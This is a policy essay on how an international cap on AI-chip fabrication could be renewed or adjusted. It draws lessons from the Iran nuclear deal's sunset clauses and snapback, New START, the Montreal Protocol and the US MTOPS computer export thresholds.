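A fabrication cap would restrict all AI accelerators, including those that run harmless products. The Statement on Superintelligence concerns only one kind of AI, and the press release that launched it, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, welcomes AI tools that help solve pressing problems. A cap would make some of those tools more expensive. Alignment research needs chips too, so a strict cap could delay the milestone required to lift it.

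Scher and colleagues would also prefer a more precise limit, one based on what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they limit computing power instead. Their draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, and a fabrication cap could similarly reserve part of each year's chips for alignment research.

Even with these exemptions, alignment milestones are poorly matched to a fabrication cap. Governments could use evidence that a method works on models up to a certain size to decide how far to raise a limit on training, but not to decide whether fabs should make two million or four million chips a year. The JCPOA had a similar mismatch, because the broader conclusion concerns hidden or diverted material, not how many centrifuges would be safe. It may therefore make more sense to tie alignment milestones mainly to limits on training. The fabrication cap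 could then have its own schedule, based on how long other countries would need to respond if someone broke the training limits.

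## The case for a cap that is renewed or adjusted at set intervals

If a fabrication cap had its own schedule, governments could review at set intervals whether the cap should continue and how high it should be. A treaty can handle these questions separately. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, had fixed limits and an end date. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has no end date, but its members can change its limits.

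With regular reviews, governments would not have to predict correctly on signing day how fast chips would improve or how long alignment research would take, because they could correct a bad guess after a year or two. But they would have to bargain again each time, and the result would depend heavily on what would happen if they failed to agree.

### Default rules and snapback

A default rule determines whether a limit lapses or continues if the parties fail to agree. Suppose a cap stands at 2 million accelerators a year. Country A wants to keep it there and country B wants 4 million, but both prefer either number to no cap. If the cap continues when they disagree, A can refuse to negotiate. If it lapses, refusing could leave A with no cap, so B can push for something close to 4 million. B is partly bluffing, since it would lose from a lapse too. The country that fears a lapse more will probably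 concede more.

The JCPOA's snapback procedure used a default rule to keep a veto in the UN Security Council from blocking the return of sanctions. To impose sanctions, the Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran by voting no. Under snapback, the Council instead voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a veto from the United States, Britain or France would restore the sanctions (UN News, 2025).

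Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the draft resolution the Council considered in September 2025. It had one operative paragraph, under which the old sanctions resolutions would "remain terminated". The draft fell short of nine votes, so the sanctions returned without anyone needing to cast a veto.

The parties disagreed over whether a country that had left the deal could still use the procedure. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after withdrawing, and most of the Council refused to recognise its complaint. A treaty with a similar procedure should say who may start it.

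Governments could use the same device to make increases in a fabrication cap temporary. If they raised the cap from 2 million to 4 million, they could require a vote every two years to keep the higher number, and the cap would return to 2 million if the vote failed. Any country with a veto could then restore the stricter cap. In MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, the default is no cap.

### Renewal and adjustment in earlier treaties

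The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a 25-year first term and an unusually strong default in favor of renewal. At the end of the term, a conference had to extend the treaty, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and a majority could decide for all members. In May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a vote.

Countries without nuclear weapons had used the approaching decision to bargain. The nuclear powers promised to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Governments completed the test ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created. After 1995, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty who felt that the nuclear powers had broken their promises could no longer threaten to withhold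 renewal. Repeated renewals would have preserved that leverage, but each one would have put the Non-Proliferation Treaty at risk.

New START had a weaker default. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. In 2020 the Trump administration made an extension conditional on a freeze covering all warheads, and the talks failed. Two days before the treaty would have lapsed, the Biden administration and Russia agreed to extend it for the full five years. No further extension was allowed, and the parties had not negotiated a successor by February 2026, so the limits ended. An agreement that expires by default can lapse because relations are bad, even if both sides still benefit from it, and a chip treaty between the United States and China would face the same danger.

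The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good example of a treaty whose limits can be changed without reopening the treaty. Its members can tighten or loosen the limits on any substance it already lists. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind every member, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change takes effect about six months later, without national ratification. Adding a new substance is much slower because it requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

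The members of the Montreal Protocol quickly used their power to adjust its limits. The original protocol only required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The evidence of damage had become stronger, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. AI companies have no comparable substitute for accelerators, so a fabrication cap would probably be harder to tighten.

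### The American limits on computer exports

The closest technical precedent is the performance threshold the United States set for computer exports. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above the threshold to certain countries but could sell any number below it, so it was quite different from a cap on production. Still, officials had to keep resetting the threshold as the technology improved, and the managers of a fabrication cap would have to do the same.

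Officials measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 it depended on the buyer's country. The table shows the levels for a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia.

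| Announced | Civilian buyers, MTOPS | Military buyers, MTOPS | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Computers up to 7,000 would be on sale worldwide by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Ordinary chips had become eight times as fast |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Companies expected to sell a 26,000-MTOPS machine widely in early 2001 |
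| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Buyers could link small computers into powerful ones |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Companies expected to sell 32-processor servers widely in early 2002 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in about a decade and never fell. Some increase was unavoidable, because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many office PCs would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

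The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the increases and repeatedly found the reasons for them inadequate. The 1996 levels relied on a government-commissioned Stanford University study. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence for its claim that exports of computers below 7,000 MTOPS couldn't be controlled. Officials couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, and nobody had assessed what countries of concern might do with the computers. The number of export licences issued fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

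Congress responded to the relaxed controls in late 1997 by passing a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in this group. The president had to justify any increase in that notification level, addressing foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. Congress then had six months, later reduced to 60 days, to review the increase, which took effect unless Congress acted to stop it.

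The six-month review was too slow for a fast-moving industry. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000), officials wanted limits that would remain effective for at least six months. An increase in the notification level announced in July 1999 took effect on 23 January 2000, and the White House announced the next increase nine days later.

In August 2000 officials set the export limit for computers at 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) because that was slightly above the 26,000-MTOPS machine that companies expected to sell. GAO found in *Export Controls* (2000) that the president's justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. It also found the control system as a whole ineffective, because people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit.

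The outgoing Clinton administration largely agreed about the clusters. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) said there were "no meaningful or effective control measures" for computer hardware. The administration wanted to remove most of the limits, but the law required it to keep using MTOPS, so it tripled the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS and asked Congress to repeal the requirements. Two months later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) called that increase inadequately justified too.

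The next increase, to 190,000, began with a letter from a group of computer companies. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that powerful servers would flood the market in early 2002, and the president's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making them. Defense officials admitted that the level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

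In 2000 GAO had called the controls ineffective because of clustering, yet in 2002 it objected to relaxing them. It partly reconciled these positions by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which concluded that clusters did not match purpose-built machines. The State Department disagreed. But GAO's main complaint was that officials had not checked what the industry told them, and that complaint did not depend on who was right about clusters.

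The measure also became outdated. MTOPS depended mostly on how fast a processor ran and left out how quickly it could fetch data from memory. The Stanford researchers had called it a poor standard in 1995, but the United States didn't replace it until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a new unit, the weighted teraflop, which at least 33 countries had agreed to use in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control group.

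The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that it could not work out how officials had chosen it. Of 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002, only one would still have needed a licence under the new threshold. Commerce Department officials replied that this showed how fast the technology was moving, and that licence applications would rise again as computers improved. Both points may be right, but changing the unit made it harder for outsiders to see how much the limit had loosened. The government has raised the threshold several times since, including after international agreements in 2009 and 2015.

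### What a formula would have done

Ordinary processors became about eight times as fast between early 1996 and February 2000. An automatic rule that raised the civilian threshold at the same rate would have brought it to 56,000 MTOPS by then, almost three times the level officials chose. If the threshold had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 150,000 MTOPS by January 2002, when the president raised it to 190,000.

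Officials therefore fell behind the market at first and then overtook it, but ended fairly close to the level a formula would have set. The reports and waiting periods seem to have affected the timing of the increases more than their eventual size.

One reason is that officials had no other basis for the number. Security agencies told the White House that no clear line separated militarily useful computers from harmless ones. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a machine of only 958 MTOPS. There was some evidence for a lower limit. In 2001 a government nuclear agency concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. But the threshold was already far above that, and enforcing a limit of 10,000 would soon have meant controlling desktop computers.

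A fabrication cap would avoid part of this problem. Clustering would not get around a limit on total computing power, because a thousand small accelerators would count as much as an equally powerful group of large ones. Only chips too weak to count as AI accelerators would escape the limit. An effective cap would also keep the supply of accelerators down, whereas the export limits did not affect how many computers companies made for the rest of the world. But reviewers would still have to decide how much computing power is safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous AI, so reviewers could easily end up using market demand as their guide.

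### Ways to reset a fabrication cap

The simplest method would be to have a technical body propose a new cap every year or two. Scher and colleagues would let governments change the limits on training runs after their treaty took effect, and think that requiring fewer parties to agree would keep it flexible. A fabrication cap could work similarly, with the technical body publishing its evidence and governments voting on the proposed cap. Annual votes would let governments correct mistakes sooner, but would make production hard to plan because chipmakers order materials and equipment well in advance.

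A formula could reduce the number of decisions. Since wafers are easy to count, the treaty could set a ceiling on computing power and convert it into a wafer quota:

*allowed wafers = annual computing ceiling ÷ computing power per wafer*

Suppose the ceiling is 2 million H100-equivalents a year and each wafer yields 50. Fabs could then process 40,000 wafers a year. If a new process node or chip design raised the yield to 65, the wafer quota would fall to about 30,800. Total computing power would stay the same, and chipmakers could still sell better chips.

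The interval matters because chips would keep improving between resets. If performance per wafer rose by 30 percent a year, for example, a quota of 40,000 wafers would allow production at a rate of 2.6 million H100-equivalents after one year and about 3.4 million after two. Actual progress could be faster or slower. An annual reset would hold production much closer to the ceiling than one every two years. The technical body could also subtract any excess from the next year's quota.

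Unlike the similar formula in Iran's enrichment plan, a wafer formula should have no minimum number that lets total capacity grow once performance passes a certain level.

The formula would work only if performance were measured accurately. Chipmakers could gain a larger quota by making their chips look weaker, for example by disabling features until after the test. Inspectors would need to test each design at its full capacity and count later upgrades. The H100-equivalent also leaves out memory, much as MTOPS did, so the technical body should be able to replace the unit without a new treaty. To keep a change of unit from hiding an increase in the cap, the body could publish the existing cap in both units before anyone proposed a new number.

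Governments would still have to decide whether the agreement itself continued. A cap that stayed in force unless members voted to end it would not expire by default, as New START did. If ending it required consensus, one country could keep it in force indefinitely, while a simple majority might end it too easily. A possible compromise is a two-thirds vote that had to include either the United States or China, although each country might reject a rule that let the other help outvote it.

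### Lobbying and hostage-taking

Every review gives opponents of a limit another chance to weaken it, and the computer industry used these chances well. When the threshold for civilian buyers rose to 12,300 MTOPS, the industry group CCIA (2000) said it had urged the change. It called the result a "temporary reprieve", so it was already looking ahead to the next increase. AI chipmakers would have far more money at stake than the computer industry did.

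A formula would leave less to argue about. Companies would still lobby over measurements, but they would find it harder to win a large increase by disputing how to test a chip than by predicting what competitors would sell. The technical body should also collect its own data. In 2002 the Commerce Department had the power to formally study foreign supply, but senior officials told GAO that it lacked the resources.

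Governments could also use a renewal to extract unrelated concessions. A country that cared less about the cap might refuse to renew it until others lifted tariffs or dropped sanctions. This threat works best if the cap lapses by default, as the New START negotiations showed. If the cap continues by default, a country that wants to end it must persuade others or withdraw. It could still threaten to withdraw, but taking responsibility for leaving is probably harder than letting a deadline pass.

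A continuing cap gives leverage to countries that prefer the current limit, because they can demand concessions before agreeing to raise it. This is a drawback, particularly for poorer countries that want more AI chips. Governments could reduce it by letting the formula handle small changes and reserving votes for large ones.

### Would the cap only go up?

The history of the export thresholds suggests that repeated adjustment tends to loosen a limit. A fabrication cap that rose by just 15 percent at each two-yearly review would double in ten years.

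The increases can also spread between countries. In 2002 the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the other Wassenaar members, whose level was still 28,000. GAO noted that this gave American exporters an advantage over foreign competitors. The shared Wassenaar level later rose to 190,000. A fabrication cap should therefore not allow members to raise their own quotas unilaterally.

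Supporters of adjustment can point to the Montreal Protocol, whose members tightened its limits. They can also argue that raising the export threshold for computers did not always loosen the controls, since a fixed threshold would have covered more and more ordinary machines. This second argument is much weaker for a fabrication cap, because an accelerator does not become less useful for training dangerous AI as accelerators become common. Better software would also let developers do more with the same chips, so a cap might have to fall to remain equally strict.

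The treaty could make the cap harder to raise than to lower. Small cuts could take effect automatically, while any increase would need a vote and would expire unless members renewed it. The treaty could also give reviewers a fixed goal, such as ensuring that other countries would have at least a year to respond if a member left and began a banned training run.

Under a fabrication cap, a proposed increase should fail unless the technical body confirms that the required warning time would remain. A duty to explain each increase would not be enough. American presidents had such a duty under the 1997 law, and GAO concluded that they had raised the thresholds on several occasions "without adequate justification", yet those increases still took effect.

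## Did the end dates license Iran's later expansion?

Iran's enrichment programme began growing enormously in 2019, well before the deal's main limits on enrichment were due to start ending in January 2026. That growth can make the critics' prediction look correct. The claim that the end dates licensed this growth could mean that they gave Iran legal permission, changed its plans, or made other governments less willing to object. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

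### Compliance before the American withdrawal

The IAEA verified ten times between January 2016 and February 2018 that Iran was meeting its commitments, according to *How Europe Can Save the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) by International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. In *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Chin and Lincy (2017) found that Iran was "largely adhering" to the main restrictions but had twice exceeded a 130-tonne cap on heavy water, which reactors like the one at Arak need, and had then disputed the cap.

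Netanyahu and Albright worried that Iran would comply and wait for the limits to expire. A government with that plan would also have passed its inspections, so Iran's inspection record doesn't refute them.

Some evidence suggests that Iran planned around the dates. In October 2015 its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, wrote to President Hassan Rouhani asking for a plan to reach 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. That is almost 38 times the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s, and Chin and Lincy calculate that it could supply almost 50 bombs a year. The 15 years match the deal's longest limits on enrichment, so the dates probably influenced Iran's timetable. But the dates did not create the ambition. Netanyahu had quoted the same figure in March 2015, before the negotiators finished the text.

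### The sunset clauses and the American withdrawal

In late 2017, members of the US Congress tried to write a law that would restore sanctions automatically if Iran expanded its programme after the limits lapsed. The attempt failed because most Democrats and some important Republicans feared that the law would make the United States violate the deal and lose European support. So the legal permission in the sunset clauses had some influence even in Washington.

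President Trump then said in a White House statement of 12 January 2018 that he would leave the deal unless Congress and the Europeans fixed it. He wanted immediate inspections at any site, sanctions on long-range missiles and limits with no expiration date, to keep Iran from a nuclear weapon "not just for ten years, but forever".

American, British, French and German negotiators met four times between February and April to work on a supplementary agreement. They agreed fairly easily on missiles, inspections and Iran's conduct in the region, but the sunset clauses were harder. The Americans wanted the Europeans to promise that sanctions would return automatically if Iran expanded its nuclear program, even if the deal allowed it. One US official asked International Crisis Group why anyone glad that Iran was twelve months away from having enough material for a bomb would not want to keep it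 there.

The Europeans refused because they thought such a promise would itself break the deal, only later. They offered to judge Iran's intentions partly by whether it was enriching more uranium than its reactors needed, to agree on which nuclear technology they would withhold after the limits ended, and to review the question with the United States after a few years. A senior Iranian official said Iran would not reopen the compromise on the dates. "We wanted two years and the U.S. wanted twenty," he said. Russia also opposed the talks, and its deputy foreign minister warned the Europeans not to "surrender to U.S. demands", according to the Arms Control Association's *Europe Works to Save the JCPOA*.

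By late April the negotiators had only a few phrases left to settle, all on the sunset clauses. It is unclear whether a finished text would have satisfied Trump. American diplomats and congressional staff put the chance at no more than 50 percent.

Trump (2018) announced the withdrawal on 8 May in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. He called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" and said that Iran could be on the verge of a nuclear breakout even if it fully complied. He also complained that the deal had given Iran billions of dollars, had inspections that were too weak, and ignored missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. As proof that Iran had lied, he cited captured Iranian documents about past weapons work that Israel had just published.

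The dates were therefore one of several reasons, and probably an important one, since they were the last obstacle in the European talks. But Trump had disliked the deal before he took office, and most of his other complaints would have applied equally to a deal with permanent limits.

The end dates most plausibly contributed to Iran's expansion by giving American opponents of the deal their best argument for leaving it while Iran was still complying. The US withdrawal then gave Iran its reason to expand. Critics had instead warned that Iran would wait and expand its program lawfully after 2026. A fabrication cap could fail in the same way, years before its end date, if a new government in one member country decided that the cap was only postponing a danger.

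### Iran's breaches from 2019

Iran kept to the limits for another year. On 8 May 2019, the first anniversary of the withdrawal, it announced that it would stop observing some of them. That July it exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit, eleven and a half years before they were due to end. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, which the deal also banned until 2031. By 23 February 2021 it had stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal altogether, according to the IAEA.

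The larger steps tended to follow some action against Iran.

| Iran's step | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| May 2019: stops observing some limits | The United States had ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
| January 2021: enriches to 20 percent | Assassins had killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 |
| April 2021: enriches to 60 percent at Natanz | Saboteurs had damaged the Natanz plant |
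| November 2022: enriches to 60 percent at Fordow too | The IAEA's board had criticised Iran for not cooperating with inspectors |
| December 2024: greatly increases 60 percent output at Fordow | The board had criticised Iran again |
| June 2025: announces a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | The board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement |

None of these steps came at a sunset date. The closest case was a rise in production of 60 percent enriched uranium in late November 2023, about six weeks after the UN missile restrictions lapsed. Those restrictions were unrelated to enrichment, and the rise only reversed a slowdown earlier that year. The pattern suggests that Iran was retaliating and trying to gain bargaining power, but Iran could also have wanted to expand anyway and used each incident as an excuse.

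Iran's legal argument did not depend on the sunset clauses either. In the deal's text, Iran says it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The text does not say that the other parties accept this position. A separate clause let any party stop performing if a serious complaint remained unresolved after a dispute process of about five weeks. Iran said it had gone through that process, but Britain, France and Germany replied in January 2020 that Iran had never properly started it.

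Iran's argument has some merit, since the United States stopped meeting its obligations first. But the clause set no limit on how far the injured party could go, so Iran could cite the same wording to justify a slightly larger stockpile in 2019 and near-weapons-grade uranium in 2021. A fabrication cap could avoid this by limiting the response, for example by letting a wronged member raise its production by no more than the other side exceeded its limit.

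Permanent limits would not have helped here. If the JCPOA had capped Iran at 5,060 centrifuges forever, with the same clauses on sanctions and disputes, Iran could have given the same reasons for breaking the cap in 2019.

The dates may even have kept Iran from leaving the deal entirely. In November 2019 Rouhani defended staying in by arguing that, if Iran did, the UN arms embargo would end the following year. Iran was already breaking several limits by then, so the prospect of the embargo ending seems to have kept it formally in the deal without making it comply.

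### Iran's programme in June 2025

The best figures come from the weeks before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued at the end of May, gives the number of centrifuge cascades at each plant. A September IAEA report with the same title estimates the stockpile on the day of the attack.

| | Allowed by the deal in June 2025 | Iran's programme |
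|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 60 percent |
| Enriched uranium | about 203 kg | 9,875 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | none | 441 kg |
| Installed centrifuges | 6,104 IR-1s, plus small test groups | more than 20,000 of four models |
| Full cascades of advanced centrifuges | none | 83 installed, 60 running |
| Fordow | up to 1,044 IR-1s, no uranium | 16 cascades, enriching to 60 percent |

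The deal limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The IAEA counts only the uranium, which is about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so the limit appears as 203 kilograms. Iran had almost 49 times that amount.

The total weight was close to what Iran held before the deal, but the material was much more dangerous. Before 2015 Iran enriched uranium to no more than 20 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026). In 2025 Fordow alone was producing more than 34 kilograms of 60 percent uranium a month. If 440 kilograms is enough for roughly ten bombs, Fordow was adding about one bomb's worth every six weeks.

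A full cascade typically held up to 174 machines. At the ratings the Institute for Science and International Security used in 2016, and based on the cascade counts, the cascades running in May 2025 could do roughly 53,000 SWU a year. That is more than ten times the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s, and over four times the 12,500 SWU that Iran's enrichment plan would have allowed at the end of year 13, in January 2029. Real output was probably somewhat lower, since cascades seldom run at full performance all year.

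Breakout time had almost disappeared. Producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium from 60 percent uranium takes only about 60 SWU, because most of the uranium-238 is already gone. The advanced centrifuges running at Fordow could do nearly 8,000 SWU a year, so they would have needed about three days, plus the time to reconnect them. The shortest breakout time President Obama forecast was that it might fall almost to zero in years 13 to 15. Iran reached that point in year 10, while every limit on stockpile and enrichment level was still formally in force.

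By June 2025, the end dates had permitted Iran very little new enrichment activity. The two that fell in 2024 allowed it only to test a few dozen advanced centrifuges and to make some without rotors. These allowances were trivial compared with the programme Iran was running.

The argument that the deal's gradual schedule helped Iran is stronger. The schedule let engineers keep working with advanced centrifuges in the first decade to prepare for later expansion, and they could use what they had learned when the deal collapsed. On the estimate above, IR-6s provided about 30 percent of Iran's running capacity in May 2025. But the IR-2m and IR-4 provided over half, and Iran had already run both models in 164-machine cascades before the deal took effect. The permitted research therefore probably sped up the expansion somewhat, but most of the expansion would have been possible without it.

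Nobody can check these figures now, because Iran removed the IAEA's surveillance equipment in June 2022. The IAEA says it will never be able to work out how many centrifuges Iran made while inspectors were not watching. For anyone worried about a secret plant, losing the deal's counts of rotors and bellows may matter as much as the extra centrifuges.

### What governments did when the dates arrived

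The first end date was October 2020, when the UN embargo on major arms sales was due to expire. That August the United States asked the Security Council to extend it, and only the Dominican Republic voted with the Americans. Britain, France and Germany abstained, although they disliked the idea of Iran buying tanks and fighter aircraft and kept European arms embargoes in place. The vote is some evidence that end dates weaken objections, but many governments were also angry that the United States had left the deal and was still trying to use the UN to enforce it.

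The missile restrictions lapsed in October 2023. Russia announced that trade in missile technology with Iran no longer needed the Security Council's approval. Because Iran was in breach of the deal, the Europeans kept their own sanctions, including some they had promised to lift then.

Valerie Lincy, who runs the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, told The Iran Primer that she expected the lapse to have little immediate effect on Iran's weapons programmes. Iran had long ignored the restrictions, and the UN's list of some 80 sanctioned people and organisations was out of date. She thought the harm would come later, from the message that limits on Iran were loosening while it was sending drones to Russia and missiles to the Houthis in Yemen. Her concern is reasonable, but the effect of the lapse is hard to separate from that of the Council's earlier failure to enforce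 the restrictions.

In 2025 an approaching end date prompted Britain, France and Germany to act. The power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October, and the procedure took 30 days, so they had to start it by mid-September. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not meet these conditions, and on 28 August the three governments started the procedure by notifying the Security Council.

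CFJC Today's *European and Iranian diplomats fail to agree* describes the dispute just before the notification. Russia had proposed delaying the expiry until the following spring, but without the Europeans' conditions. Iran argued that the Europeans had no legal basis for using snapback because they had not upheld the deal after 2018, especially by not delivering the promised economic benefits. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time, three weeks before the power to restore them would have ended.

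Britain, France and Germany could have tried this at any time after Iran began breaking the limits in 2019. They waited because they hoped to revive the deal and because Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if they went ahead. They seem to have acted when they did because their power to do so was about to expire.

A deadline of this kind can also force governments to escalate at a bad moment. In 2025 the deadline came two months after a war, while inspectors were trying to get back into Iran. The JCPOA created this problem by letting snapback expire years before the main limits. In a fabrication cap, the power to punish violations should last at least as long as the cap.

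### Iran's declaration that the deal was over

Snapback also cancelled the end date. Under Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council would close Iran's case after ten years only if nobody had restored the old sanctions first. Once the sanctions returned, the ten-year clause ended with the other concessions, and the older resolutions have no expiry date. According to *The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program* (Shine, 2025), those resolutions require Iran to stop all uranium enrichment. So for governments that accept the snapback as valid, an open-ended ban replaced enrichment limits that were about to loosen.

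Iran, Russia and China do not accept the restoration of UN sanctions in September 2025. On 18 October 2025 Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, along with every restriction on its nuclear programme. The three governments told the UN that the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue was over.

Even if the snapback had been invalid, the ten-year date would not have given Iran that much freedom. The deal's text says that its milestones, including the end of the resolution, do not affect how long each commitment lasts. The limits on stockpile and enrichment level were to continue until 2031, though Iran could still argue that American and European conduct had released it from them.

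This is the clearest case of Iran claiming that an end date permitted more than it did. The claim made little practical difference, because Iran had abandoned the limits years earlier and the bombing in June had stopped its enrichment. A government that had been complying until then could do more harm by treating the end of one part of an agreement as the end of all of it. One remedy would be to end the enforcement powers and the limits on the same day.

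### The later sunsets were never tried

The JCPOA's dates were never fairly tested, because none of them arrived while both the United States and Iran were keeping the deal. The most important were the start of larger-scale enrichment in January 2026 and the end of the stockpile and enrichment limits in 2031. By January 2026, the deal had collapsed and Iran's main enrichment plants were damaged or destroyed.

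The missing test matters most for the claim about other governments' will to object. They responded forcefully to Iran after 2019. The Europeans restored UN sanctions, and Israel and the United States bombed the plants. American demands had also become stricter. In April 2025 the US envoy Steve Witkoff first said that Iran would have to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent, the deal's limit, and a day later said that it had to stop enriching, according to The Iran Primer. But all these governments were responding to an Iran that had broken its limits, so their actions don't show whether they would have objected to an Iran that had kept them, which was the critics' worry.

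The 2018 talks are the best available evidence on that question, and they partly support the critics. Britain, France and Germany would not agree to punish Iran automatically for growth that the deal allowed. Germany refused even though its chancellor, Angela Merkel, said at the time that the deal was "not sufficient" to contain Iran. The Europeans felt bound by what they had signed. If Iran had followed its enrichment plan exactly, they would probably have tolerated the growth to 12,500 SWU. Their reaction to 100,000 SWU or to 60 percent enrichment after 2031 is much harder to guess, because they had said they would compare Iran's programme with its civilian needs.

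Iran's own intentions are no easier to establish. A government that was content with a small programme would have complied until 2018, and so would one that was waiting for 2031. After the United States withdrew, either might have expanded its programme to put pressure on Washington. The record shows that Iran could expand very quickly without an end date permitting it, but not whether Iran would have expanded that much if the United States had stayed in the deal.

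### The nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia

Critics also expected the dates to encourage Iran's neighbours to seek their own nuclear capabilities. In his withdrawal speech, Trump predicted that letting the deal stand would lead to a nuclear arms race in the Middle East, because other countries would want their weapons ready by the time Iran had its own.

In July 2026 Trump approved a nuclear cooperation agreement that could bring uranium enrichment to Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal Compromises Essential Nonproliferation Guardrails* (2026), a statement by opponents of the agreement, the two countries would spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If the study favoured enrichment, the United States would build the plant as a "black box", where Saudi Arabia would host the technology without learning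 how it works. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which earlier American administrations had insisted on. Congress would have 90 days of continuous session to block the agreement once Trump submitted it.

The Saudi agreement has something like a sunset clause. The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment after ten years, alone or with another country's help, even if Washington objected. If the report is right, Trump accepted a time limit for Saudi Arabia similar to those he had called unacceptable for Iran.

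The timing of the agreement fits poorly with the idea that Iran's sunset clauses caused it, although the agreement seems to confirm the regional prediction by bringing Iran's main rival closer to enriching uranium. By July 2026 the JCPOA was dead, Iran's enrichment had been at a standstill for a year, and the United States was demanding that it not resume. If Saudi Arabia had mainly feared a lawful expansion of Iran's program after 2026 or 2031, its interest in enrichment should have faded.

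Saudi leaders have given other reasons. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2023 that his country would need a nuclear weapon if Iran obtained one, whether lawfully or not. The energy minister said the same year that Saudi Arabia planned to use its own uranium and complete "the entire nuclear fuel cycle". Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, much of which probably survived the bombing, may worry the Saudis more than any expired clause. The United States also had its own reasons to sign, including reactor sales and closer ties with Riyadh.

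The JCPOA may still have influenced Saudi Arabia in a different way. By accepting enrichment in Iran at all, the six powers made it harder to tell a friendly country that it could have none. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that the Saudi terms could in turn make it harder to negotiate an effective agreement with Iran, which can ask why it should give up something its rival may be allowed.

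Permanent limits would not have removed this grievance, because a deal that let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges forever would also have accepted Iranian enrichment. Whether or not a fabrication cap had an end date, countries left out of it could similarly complain that members were keeping their fabs.

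## How quickly chip and software progress would outrun a fabrication cap

The Iran deal collapsed politically before better centrifuges had time to weaken its limits. A fabrication cap would face faster technological change. If permitted output stays the same while chips improve and software needs fewer calculations, AI developers can keep advancing without anyone violating the cap.

### Growth in chip output

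Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia starts selling its next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI calculates that the total computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

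This pace would be hard to sustain even without a cap. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

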